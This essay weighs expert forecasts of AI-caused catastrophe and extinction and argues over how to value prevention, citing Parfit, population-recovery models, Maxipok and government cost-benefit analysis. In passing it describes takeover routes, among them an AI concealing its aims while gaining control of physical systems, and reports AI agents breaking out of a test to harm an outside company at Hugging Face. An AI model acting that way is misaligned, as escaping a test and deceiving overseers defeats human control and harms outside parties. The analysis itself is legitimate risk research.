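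Few people in either group completed the core tasks: about four (5.2 percent) with language models and about five (6.6 percent) without. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 68.8 percent of that group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with language models slightly reducing the chance of success or more than doubling it.

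The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists. It casts doubt on the fivefold increase in the experts' forecast, at least to the extent that the increase depended on novices. It doesn't show how much the same models could help trained biologists, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns a funded team with recent doctorates. The models in the trial are also more than a year old, so the result is reassuring about current models only if a year of progress made no difference.

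### The death of a tenth of humanity

The LEAP panel also gave probabilities for a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10 percent of people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. The table shows the overall figures, which the Greek site insider.gr relayed in *Bloomberg*, beside those for the smaller event.

| AI-caused event | By the end of | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
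|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% | 70% |
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2030 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| | 2050 | 2% | 0.88% |
| | 2100 | 5% | 2.4% |

The superforecasters thought the smaller event more likely than the experts did, and the larger one less likely. By 2050, the experts considered the smaller event 31 times as likely as the larger, and the superforecasters about 80 times. But a tenth of humanity is about 16 million times as many people as 50. A 2 percent chance of losing 820 million people comes to 16.4 million expected deaths. Nearly all the expected deaths therefore come from the larger event, which forecasters have the least evidence about, and even a large error in the forecast for the smaller event would hardly change the total.

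The answers also depended on how fast AI improves. In the panel's slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent in the slow scenario and 10 percent in the rapid one. For 2030, the figures were 0.08 percent and 1 percent. Assuming rapid progress, the experts attributed about two-thirds of the risk of a catastrophe this size to AI.

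The Forecasting Research Institute reports that optimists and pessimists agreed in their written explanations that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before anything killed a tenth of humanity. A first catastrophe might also make a later one more likely. Both groups' explanations described routes to catastrophe that included engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons, a rogue AI, and a nuclear conflict escalated by AI. Researchers have studied this last route in simulated crises.

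Another group of experts gave much higher figures in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They judged each of 24 risks more than 5 percent likely to cause catastrophic outcomes even with practical countermeasures. They put five above 10 percent, including weapons and cyberattacks, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. The experts answered anonymously in three rounds in late 2025 and saw their peers' reasoning between rounds, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

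If the 24 risks were independent and each had a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, at least one catastrophe would be about 71 percent likely. The LEAP experts gave a 0.3 percent chance that a tenth of humanity, or 820 million people, would die by 2030. The two groups were almost certainly thinking of disasters of different sizes, since unemployment, one of the 24 risks, is very unlikely to kill that many people in five years.

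For MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap*, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the years 2025 to 2030. The heatmap shows the average. If one expert puts 50 points on "catastrophic" and nine put none there, the average is 5 percent, while the median is zero. The study is therefore more useful for ranking the 24 risks than for estimating how likely any of them is to kill a given number of people.

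### How often would a catastrophe end in extinction?

An older exercise, the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, put both questions to the same people. It ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, and the organizers published the results in 2023. They paid participants to persuade one another and asked them to estimate the probabilities, by 2100, of more than a tenth of humanity dying within a five-year period and of human extinction. The tournament defined extinction as a population below 5,000, which is slightly less strict than the death of every human being.

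The figures for all causes together are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The tournament also had separate questions about AI.

| Cause | Group | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | domain experts | 20% | 6% | 30% |
| Any | superforecasters | 9% | 1% | 11% |
| AI | domain experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
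| AI | superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |

The last column is a rough estimate of how often a catastrophe would end in extinction. Even the experts, the more worried group, thought about three in four AI catastrophes would not end in extinction. The shares are approximate because each is one median divided by another, and the person in the middle on one question may not have been in the middle on the other.

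Applying the AI shares to the 2026 panel's forecasts gives a probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 of about 1.25 percent among experts and 0.4 percent among superforecasters. The shares come from people who had never used ChatGPT, so these figures indicate the order of magnitude at best.

### Why did experts and superforecasters disagree?

In the 2022 tournament, the experts' estimated probability of extinction by AI was nearly eight times the superforecasters'. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views. Some participants later blamed the format, which relied on written comments that could go unanswered for more than a week.

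One explanation is that the two groups contained different kinds of people. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Half the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear war and pandemics. This suggests that their answers depended partly on how dangerous they thought the world was in general, as well as on what they knew about AI.

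The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to find out why people disagree about AI risk. In spring 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, discussed the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median estimate was 20 percent in the worried group and 0.12 percent among the sceptics. The definition covered only extinction or a collapse that lasted a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a tiny world economy. An AI takeover that left most people alive and the economy running would not have counted, although it might permanently disempower humanity.

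The 2026 panel suggests that much of the original gap between experts and superforecasters depended on who counted as an expert. The tournament's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12 percent, while the panel's experts put it at 5 percent. The superforecasters' estimate barely changed, from 2.13 to 2.4 percent, so the ratio between the two groups' estimates fell from nearly six to about two. The superforecasters' estimate for 2030 rose tenfold, though, from 0.01 to 0.1 percent.

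Their record is a good reason to take that estimate for 2030 seriously, but a weaker reason to prefer their view of 2100, because nobody has a record of accurate forecasts over 74 years. The experts know more about the technology, but they aren't necessarily good at judging how governments would respond to a disaster, and much of the answer depends on that response.

### What do AI researchers say when asked directly?

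The most widely quoted figure comes from the AI Impacts survey. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article, covers the latest round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. It sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at leading AI venues in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 answers remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

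The researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10 percent and the average was 18.3 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a year earlier the median was 5 percent and the average was 16.2 percent. The median doubled while the average rose only slightly, so the change came mainly from researchers with mid-range estimates rather than the most alarmed.

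The question combined extinction with disempowerment and, in its general version, set no deadline, so the result doesn't support the 10 percent chance that AI will kill everyone that news reports often cite. Someone who thought extinction practically impossible but permanent disempowerment fairly likely could have answered 10 percent. The same researchers worried more about other dangers. Around 70 percent were substantially or extremely concerned about dangerous groups getting powerful tools such as engineered viruses, compared with 46 percent who were that concerned about a powerful AI with badly set goals.

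The low response rate could bias the result in either direction. Worried researchers may be more likely to reply, but the survey probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to. Estimates can vary greatly depending on who answers. At the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, 59 attendees gave a median of 25 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The audience at a public event at Harvard gave about 50 percent on a question adapted from AI Impacts, before the event began.

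Wording can matter even more. In a public survey connected with the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 percent when people answered in percentages and one in 15 million when they answered in odds, a 750,000-fold difference. The two versions gave different examples of small probabilities, so the format may not explain all of the difference. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected the effect to be smaller for experts and superforecasters, who are more used to the subject or to probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect a thousandth as large would still change estimates by a factor of 750.

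Even AI researchers' forecasts depend on how the question is worded. In the AI Impacts survey, they gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the year was 2098.

Estimates from famous individuals add little precision. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 percent (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). Hinton called 10 percent within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody knows how to estimate it (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026). Their worry is informative because both know the technology well, but the number is an expression of that worry, which is how Hinton presented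 it.

### Could anything kill everyone?

In 2025, researchers at the think tank RAND examined whether AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, a pathogen or deliberate changes to the climate. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, they concluded that extinction was possible but extremely difficult to bring about. They considered nuclear war and climate change unlikely routes, and pandemics a greater threat.

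The main reason is that people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. To reach even the tournament's threshold of 5,000 survivors, a disaster would have to leave fewer than one person in 1.6 million alive.

Michael Vermeer, one of the RAND researchers, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that an AI system would have to pursue extinction as a goal, gain control of key physical systems, get people's help while hiding its purpose, and keep running once humans were gone. This is a strong argument against sudden extinction by accident or by today's systems. It is weaker against a much more capable AI, because the researchers could assess only the methods they thought of. They also considered only extinction, so they would not have counted a nuclear war that killed billions but left survivors.

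Some critics think predictions of extinction are too vague to assess. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argued that scientific claims must be open to disproof. Her objection is hard to answer for the prediction as a whole, since nobody can test it. But a prediction of extinction depends on narrower claims, and researchers can test some of those, as Hong and colleagues did.

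In October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki proposed a way to separate these claims. They trace a sequence in which an AI-related hazard has real effects, the effects spread widely, attempts to intervene fail, civilization suffers a catastrophe, and preservation or recovery fails. Each step needs its own evidence because evidence for one does not establish the next. They do not estimate a probability of extinction.

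The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, is direct evidence that AI agents can get out of a test and damage an outside company, but not that such damage would spread around the world or that people could not recover from it. The RAND study deals mostly with the last part of the sequence, in which any survivors would also have to die out.

Sienicki and Sienicki add that blocking a necessary step in a sequence of events leading to catastrophe lowers the risk from that sequence, though catastrophe may still come about in another way. A government can therefore judge whether a safeguard blocks a particular step without settling whether the chance of extinction is 0.4 percent or 10 percent.

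## Is extinction different in kind from other mass catastrophes?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Peace is better than the 99 percent war, which is better than extinction. Parfit asked which of these two differences in value is larger.

Measured in deaths, the difference between peace and a war that kills 99 percent of people is far larger than the difference between that war and extinction. With today's population, the war would kill about 8.1 billion people, and extinction would kill only 82 million more. Parfit expected most people to consider the first difference greater. He thought the second was much greater, because killing the last 1 percent would also prevent every later generation from existing.

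*Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2023) quotes Parfit's reasoning. Civilization is a few thousand years old, and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion. If that whole possible history lasted a day, everything so far would fill a fraction of a second. Bostrom conservatively estimates that at least 10¹⁶ people could still live, about 1.2 million times the number alive now. On that figure, the deaths in the war hardly affect the comparison.

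The argument rests on several premises:

- The future would be long if humanity avoided extinction.
- It would be good, meaning that future lives would on balance be worth living.
- Future lives are worth counting, so that a good life in the distant future adds as much value as one today.
- Survivors of a lesser catastrophe would recover. Alexandrie and Eden call this assumption "Recovery".

The third premise is an ethical claim that many people reject. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* points out that even without this premise, extinction would be a vast harm to the people alive at the time.

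### How do people judge the three cases?

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's prediction. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the share of people killed from 99 to 80 percent, to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked no catastrophe, the 80 percent catastrophe and extinction from best to worst. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the gap between the first two or the last two was greater.

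Some participants read different versions of the scenario. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, and in a fourth, survivors would have a very long future without war, crime or depression. The table shows how many participants judged the difference between a catastrophe affecting 80 percent and one affecting 100 percent to be the greater of the two differences.

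| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People die, no further information | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | not tested | not tested |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | not tested | not tested |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not tested | not tested |
| Survivors reach a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

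The samples ranged from 1,251 people in Britain to 71 in the group devoted to existential risk. Among the public, every difference from the basic version was statistically significant except the one for sterilization in the United States.

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences. But the utopia version both described a better future and guaranteed that the survivors would recover, whereas participants given the reminder read only that they might. That guarantee may explain part of the rise from 50 to 77 percent in Britain.

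The experiments can't settle which gap is really greater, but they suggest that many people who disagree with Parfit would accept his conclusion if they shared his premises about the future. In a separate American sample, people expected the future to be only about as good as the present.

People can think extinction is bad without making its prevention a top priority. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of Americans in its surveys called extinction within a century bad. In one survey, 63 percent agreed that preventing it should be society's very highest priority. But when another group ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

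The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 percent, and thought it would have to reach 30 percent to become the top priority. Coleman and colleagues then asked some participants in a new sample to first consider how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be to become the top priority. This lowered the probability they required for extinction from 20 to 9.5 percent, but didn't significantly change how they ranked extinction against other issues. Participants apparently didn't set their priorities by multiplying the probability of a loss by its size, so those priorities are weak evidence for or against an argument that relies on this calculation.

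### Would the population recover?

Suppose the 99 percent war left humanity 99 percent smaller forever. However long the future, the war would then destroy 99 percent of it, and killing the survivors would destroy only the remaining 1 percent. Parfit's conclusion that killing the survivors would be the greater loss holds in a very long future only if we expect more than half as many people to live after the war as would have lived without it.

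Alexandrie and Eden examined what three population models imply about recovery. They began with disasters that kill people but leave farmland, factories and other resources intact.

If social norms determine how many children families aim to have, a disaster doesn't change how many children the survivors have. A population that loses half its members then stays half as large as it would have been.

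In the **Malthusian model**, natural resources limit the population. After a disaster, each survivor has more land and income, so people have more children until the population returns to its limit. Of the three models, only this one clearly supports Recovery.

Economists commonly use the Barro-Becker model to study modern fertility. In this model, having fewer workers raises wages. Higher wages let people afford more children, but they also increase the income people lose by taking time away from work, which discourages them from having children. In Alexandrie and Eden's calculation, the population partly recovers from losses below about 13 percent. Larger losses grow over time, so the eventual percentage loss is greater than the loss in the disaster itself.

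Recovery is even harder when a disaster destroys property as well as killing people. If a nuclear war killed half the population and destroyed half the capital, each survivor would have as much capital as before. Wages would not change, and in standard economic models neither would the number of children per family, so the population would stay 50 percent lower.

Alexandrie and Eden compare risks by dividing the percentage of lives lost in the long run by the percentage lost at once. For extinction, both are 100 percent, so the ratio is 1. The ratio is also 1 for a war that halves both the current population and the number of future lives, so Alexandrie and Eden consider preventing such a war as cost-effective as preventing extinction. This assumes that governments already divide their money so that an extra dollar spent on any risk does equal good for living people. Governments rarely do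 this, so the ratio is a better guide to which losses last than to where a dollar does the most good.

The models give good reason not to assume recovery. They are much less convincing as million-year forecasts, because technology might completely change how people reproduce in that time. Malthusian limits could also return if shortages of land or energy constrained AI-driven growth.

Estimates of future lives can depend heavily on whether an effect is assumed to be permanent. Alexandrie and Eden estimate that $100 spent on bed nets against malaria, combined with investment for the people whose lives the nets save, would add 275 billion future lives, about 1,000 times an earlier estimate for spending on biosecurity. They don't take the figure literally, and it is better read as a warning against assuming that any effect lasts forever.

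### Two programmes compared

Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. Programme A cuts the chance of an event that would kill 820 million people by one percentage point. Programme B cuts the chance of extinction by 0.05 percentage points.

Among people alive today, A saves 8.2 million lives in expectation (0.01 × 820 million) and B saves 4.1 million (0.0005 × 8.2 billion). If only these lives count, A is twice as good.

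B also protects future generations. If A's event doesn't reduce the number of future lives, B is better if 0.0005 times the value of the lost future exceeds its 4.1 million-life deficit, which means the future must be worth more than 8.2 billion further lives. With a steady population of 8.2 billion and lives of 80 years, that many people are born in 80 years, so the threshold is low for anyone who counts future people equally. If each future life counted for only a tenth as much as a present one, 800 years would be enough, so B's advantage doesn't depend on a billion-year future or on settling other planets.

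The assumption that A's event removes no future lives matters much more. The table shows what happens if the event permanently removes a share of all future lives.

| Share of the future lost in A's event | B wins if the future holds more than | Years of births at today's population |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.2 billion lives | 80 |
| 1% | 10.25 billion lives | 100 |
| 4% | 41 billion lives | 400 |
| 5% or more | A always wins | |

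If the permanent loss is 5 percent, A protects as much of the future as B (1 percent of 5 percent is 0.05 percent) and still saves more people alive today. If fertility follows social norms, the permanent loss is 10 percent, and A is twice as good as B however long the future lasts. The Barro-Becker calculation implies some recovery from a loss this size, so the permanent loss would be below 10 percent, though not necessarily below 5. If the event A guards against could lead to an existential catastrophe, that would also count in A's favor.

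An official choosing between the programmes would therefore learn more from studying recovery than from refining estimates of how many people might live in the next billion years. If the population eventually returns to its former path, the share of lives lost over the long run could be tiny, and B would be clearly better. Parfit's argument can support B, but it does not make every reduction in extinction risk better than every reduction in the risk of a smaller catastrophe.

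### Where does "existential" begin?

Extinction has a fairly sharp boundary, because either someone is alive or nobody is. Existential catastrophe has a much less clear one, because potential can be lost in degrees. For example, one permanent world regime might leave humanity with 49 percent of the value it could have achieved, and another might leave it with 51 percent. If an existential catastrophe must destroy most of humanity's potential, only the first regime counts as one, even though the difference between the two is small compared with what is lost under either.

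The number of deaths doesn't determine whether a catastrophe is existential, because the definition depends on recovery. Someone who reserves a special moral status for existential catastrophes therefore has to explain why a small factual difference near the boundary should matter so much.

One possible answer is that small differences can have large effects. Suppose survivors of a war can rebuild if they save enough seed and technical knowledge, but their descendants will die out if they save slightly less. We would classify these two outcomes differently because they lead to entirely different futures. The case for treating extinction as continuous with other catastrophes is strong if many intermediate futures are likely, but weak if most civilizations either recover fully or fail.

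Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue against a sharp boundary for a different reason in *What Is AI Safety?* They think AI safety research should cover any work to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including bias and loss of privacy. Many harms of different sizes have a common source. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained such material. Some catastrophic dangers, such as the permanent loss of political power, are larger versions of problems that researchers already study.

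They also worry that defining the field by future catastrophes would automatically give present harms low priority and exclude the people who understand those harms from policy debates. They recommend shared conferences and journals, and oppose separate "ethics" and "safety" teams at AI companies.

This is a good case against dividing researchers who could learn from one another, but harms with a common cause aren't necessarily equally bad. The same faulty wiring can blow a fuse or burn down a house. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that work on catastrophes should come first if it reduces more harm, though they suspect it doesn't. The answer depends partly on whether the loss of future generations counts as harm, the question Parfit raised. Someone could accept their broad definition of the field and still spend most of its money on preventing extinction.

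### Are most futures either near-best or near-worthless?

Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, short for "maximize the probability of an OK outcome", where an outcome is OK if it avoids existential catastrophe. He argued that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones.

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue against the Maxipok rule with a hypothetical case in which terrorists may soon be able to kill everyone with biological weapons. Maxipok favors creating a strong world government that would reduce the chance of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero, even though it would permanently make the future 5 percent less valuable by entrenching authoritarian control.

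If the best available future is worth 100, then without the government there is a 99 percent chance of reaching it, for an expected value of 99. With the government, the future is certain to be worth 95. MacAskill and Assadi distinguish between the gain from a lower chance of catastrophe (here 1 point) and the change in value if humanity survives (here a loss of 5 points). Overall, the government lowers expected value by 4 points.

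Maxipok would be a safe rule if intermediate values such as 95 hardly ever occurred. MacAskill and Assadi examine three reasons for thinking so.

A decent civilization might naturally improve until it came close to the best possible one. But an immortal dictator who controlled the world might never discover what is good or care about it.

There might be a limit to how good a civilization can be, so that any happy and peaceful one would already be near it. The limit would have to be low enough for most surviving civilizations to approach it, but high enough that today's world is not yet close. There also seems to be no such limit on how bad things can get, so terrible futures could differ greatly in how bad they are, and survival could even be bad on average.

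The best use of resources might be thousands of times better than ordinary uses, which would make nearly every ordinary future close to worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this claim, but they point out that different groups could divide the resources. If one group used 30 percent of the resources perfectly and everyone else wasted the rest, the future would still have about 30 percent of its possible value.

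The division of resources is MacAskill and Assadi's strongest point because it doesn't depend on knowing what the best future looks like. It shows that intermediate futures are possible and, in a world with many centers of power, fairly likely, but not that anyone can predictably improve them. That would require present choices to have lasting effects. MacAskill and Assadi think this could happen through "lock-in", when a set of values, institutions or holdings of power becomes practically permanent. An AI system could enforce a constitution indefinitely, for example by copying itself and checking the copies against the original. They consider lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction.

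Their conclusion offers little support for concentrating on smaller disasters. They still judge actions mainly by the effect on the distant future, and they want more work on subjects such as the rights of digital beings and the ownership of resources in space. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, proposes setting priorities by whether decisions could change the future's expected value by at least 0.1 percent. An attack that killed 60 people would meet that threshold only if it permanently changed institutions or values.

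### Irreversibility and the use of a rough rule

Unlike other catastrophes, extinction leaves nobody to recover from it. Survivors of a war that killed 99 percent of people might fail to rebuild, but they could keep trying for thousands of years.

Nobody could learn from extinction. After a plane crash, investigators can find the faulty part and have airlines replace it. Safeguards against extinction have to work the first time, so they must be based on forecasts and smaller failures. This matters even to someone who gives future generations no weight, because it affects how to protect the people alive today. Permanent disempowerment is similar, since people might understand their mistake but be unable to correct it. Irreversibility is therefore a better argument for treating existential catastrophes as special than for singling out extinction.

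Preventing extinction once doesn't prevent it permanently. Ben Millwood raised this objection in a reply to Hutchinson's (2026) online post *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* If the danger stayed high, humanity might survive this decade and die out in the next.

At a constant 0.1 percent chance of extinction a year, humanity would last another 1,000 years on average, far short of a billion. But at today's population, about 100 billion people would be born in that time, over 12 times the number required for Programme B to have the advantage if A's event would not reduce the number of future lives. B would lose its advantage only if the annual risk of extinction stayed above about 1.25 percent. Millwood's objection greatly weakens claims about astronomical numbers of future lives, but it barely affects the modest case for preventing extinction.

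Giving priority to existential risks can be a useful rule even though the category has a vague boundary. A doctor can treat severe burns first without an exact definition of "severe", because most burns are clearly severe or clearly not. The priority rule can likewise save people from estimating the value of the whole future each time they make a decision. It works badly when a safeguard does large, permanent harm of its own, as the world government does. Anyone using the rule should check for such harm before accepting a measure on the grounds that it lowers the chance of extinction.

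### Why do many longtermists now stress extinction less?

Longtermists give great weight to how present decisions affect the distant future. Hutchinson, who shares this concern, observed in May 2026 that many of them had shifted their focus from human extinction to other dangers, especially the risk that a small group could use AI to seize extreme power.

She gave several reasons. Current AI systems understand human wishes better than many people expected ten years ago, which makes a system with completely alien goals seem less likely. AI is improving gradually enough for ambitious people to plan how to control it, but perhaps too fast for governments to adapt. She also thought American government was in worse shape for this period than longtermists might have expected.

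Hutchinson did not fully trust the change. People may have moved because power struggles at AI companies made the danger of concentrated power vivid, or because more of the public takes that danger seriously than extinction. Neither reason is evidence about which danger is greater. She also doubted that people today can predictably shape the very distant future, since the effects of most actions fade within years or centuries. Preventing extinction had seemed to her a rare exception.

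William MacAskill replied that AI takeover and extinction are different questions. He put the chance that the human species would survive past 2100 if AI disempowered it at more than 50 percent, and perhaps 80 percent or more. Keeping some people alive would take a tiny share of the resources available to such systems, so even a slight motive would be enough. Another commenter found the arguments that disempowerment would probably end in extinction quite compelling.

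MacAskill estimated a less than 1 percent chance that an event by 2100 would permanently prevent life from Earth from spreading to the stars. He thought it more than 50 percent likely that some event by then would meaningfully change civilization's long-term value, but less likely that anyone could predict whether the change would be for better or worse. Judging which possibility matters more requires knowing the size of the change as well as its probability. A 50 percent chance of losing 2 percent of the future's value is as bad as a 1 percent chance of losing all of it, and a 50 percent chance of a smaller loss would be less bad.

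The shift may also be a response to how money and labor are already divided. MacAskill estimated that the effective altruism and AI safety communities still devoted 10 to 100 times as much of both to AI safety as to preventing extreme concentrations of power. Someone could think extinction is the worst possible outcome and still assign the next researcher to concentration of power because it is more neglected.

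In February he had asked 16 people at a summit on existential security where they would send a highly capable person. They ranked AI-enabled concentration of power first, misaligned AI that seeks power second, and biological risks fifth. He warned that the sample was tiny and probably unrepresentative, but these longtermists' first choice was a danger that might last indefinitely without killing anyone. They had not moved towards the mass-casualty attacks that current laws emphasize.

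## How much is prevention worth if only people alive today count?

Parfit's argument for putting extinction first depends on the value of future generations. Cost-benefit analysis, which governments already use to price safety, can leave those generations out. Under this method, a policy is worth adopting if its benefits, measured in money, exceed its costs. To apply it to a crash barrier or a limit on air pollution, officials need to put a price on reducing the risk of death.

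Economists value reductions in the risk of death using the value of a statistical life. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. On average, one fewer of them would die, and together they would pay $14.2 million, so that is the value of one statistical life. It reflects what people would pay for a small reduction in risk, not a price at which anyone would agree to die. Economists estimate it by asking people what they would pay, or by measuring the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs.

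The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), whose figures the department updates, puts the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

Suppose a programme cuts by 0.1 percentage points the chance that all 340 million Americans die. It would save 340,000 lives on average, worth about $4.8 trillion, or $14,200 per American. The table gives the value of the same cut for smaller disasters, counting only deaths.

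| Americans killed | Lives saved on average by a 0.1-point cut | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 340 million (everyone) | 340,000 | $4.8 trillion |
| 3.4 million (1 percent) | 3,400 | $48 billion |
| 5,000 | 5 | $71 million |
| 50 | 0.05 | $710,000 |

Under this method, the value of preventing a disaster is proportional to the number of people it would kill, with nothing added for the end of the human species. Cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is therefore worth as much as cutting the chance of the disaster that kills 1 percent of people by 10 percentage points.

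### A $400 billion programme

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2024) apply this method to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use Ord's estimates for the next century, which are 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 17 percent, or 1.85 percent per decade. An American's risk of dying in such a catastrophe over the next ten years is then about 1 percent, ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

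Shulman and Thornley treat Ord's AI figure as a chance that 5 billion people die. It doesn't quite fit that use, because Ord was estimating the chance of an existential catastrophe, which most people might survive.

Their programme includes prototype vaccines, safer laboratories and a network that looks for new pathogens in wastewater. It would also take American missiles off hair-trigger alert, keep AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons, and pay for research on AI safety and governance. The costs add up to about $320 billion over ten years, but they use $400 billion to be safe. Biosecurity accounts for about $300 billion of the total and AI for at most $10 billion, although they estimate that AI is the largest of the three risks.

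They then calculate the benefit to the United States from deliberately cautious assumptions:

1. The programme cuts the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points.
2. A catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 points.
3. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
4. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the official range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
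5. The government pays at the start and the benefit comes only after ten years. Discounting at 7 percent a year reduces it to $646 billion.

About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Their share is worth $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that cut, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits to all Americans, including those not yet born, are over 20 times the cost.

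A calculation in one of their footnotes may be more persuasive, because it needs no estimate of an unprecedented disaster. Economists estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. The biosecurity measures cost slightly less than that. Most of the programme could therefore pay for itself by reducing the risk of another pandemic like COVID-19, from which humanity recovered.

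### What would longtermism add?

Shulman and Thornley compare this approach with a "strong longtermist policy", which would treat losing future generations as an overwhelming moral loss. It would spend far more on AI and pandemics, including on measures that cost more than they are worth to people alive now. It would probably move some money away from work on nuclear war, which Ord thinks is 50 times more likely to happen this century than to destroy humanity's potential. It would also build refuges where a small group could survive a catastrophe and start again, though these would save few of the people alive today.

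They argue that all this would lower existential risk only a little further, because the best measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and the benefits of different measures overlap. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread, and a 10 percent chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 percent. Safer research that halves the first chance removes 0.5 percentage points of risk. If an early-warning network has already halved the second chance, safer research removes only 0.25 points.

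The example shows why returns diminish, but a longtermist who expects trillions of future lives would still pay a great deal for the last 0.25 points. The best measures also may not all pass the ordinary test. Shulman and Thornley support the claim that they do with a chart, but they placed the measures on it by judgment and call the positions provisional.

Their political argument is better. A government that cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in existential risk would lose its voters. They propose counting citizens' moral commitments in the analysis instead, which would in effect let longtermists persuade people to pay for refuges voluntarily. If Americans were willing to contribute an average of $5 each per year, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year.

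### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

The Stanford economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers AI alone. In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption and safety. At the end of a period, usually ten years, AI either kills everyone or never threatens them again. Money spent on safety reduces consumption now but raises the chance of being alive later. The best amount satisfies this condition:

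s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, *δ* is the risk that remains, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. If that life is valued at $10 million and a year's consumption is $56,000, *v* is about 180. With what Jones considers low values for the other terms, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8 percent.

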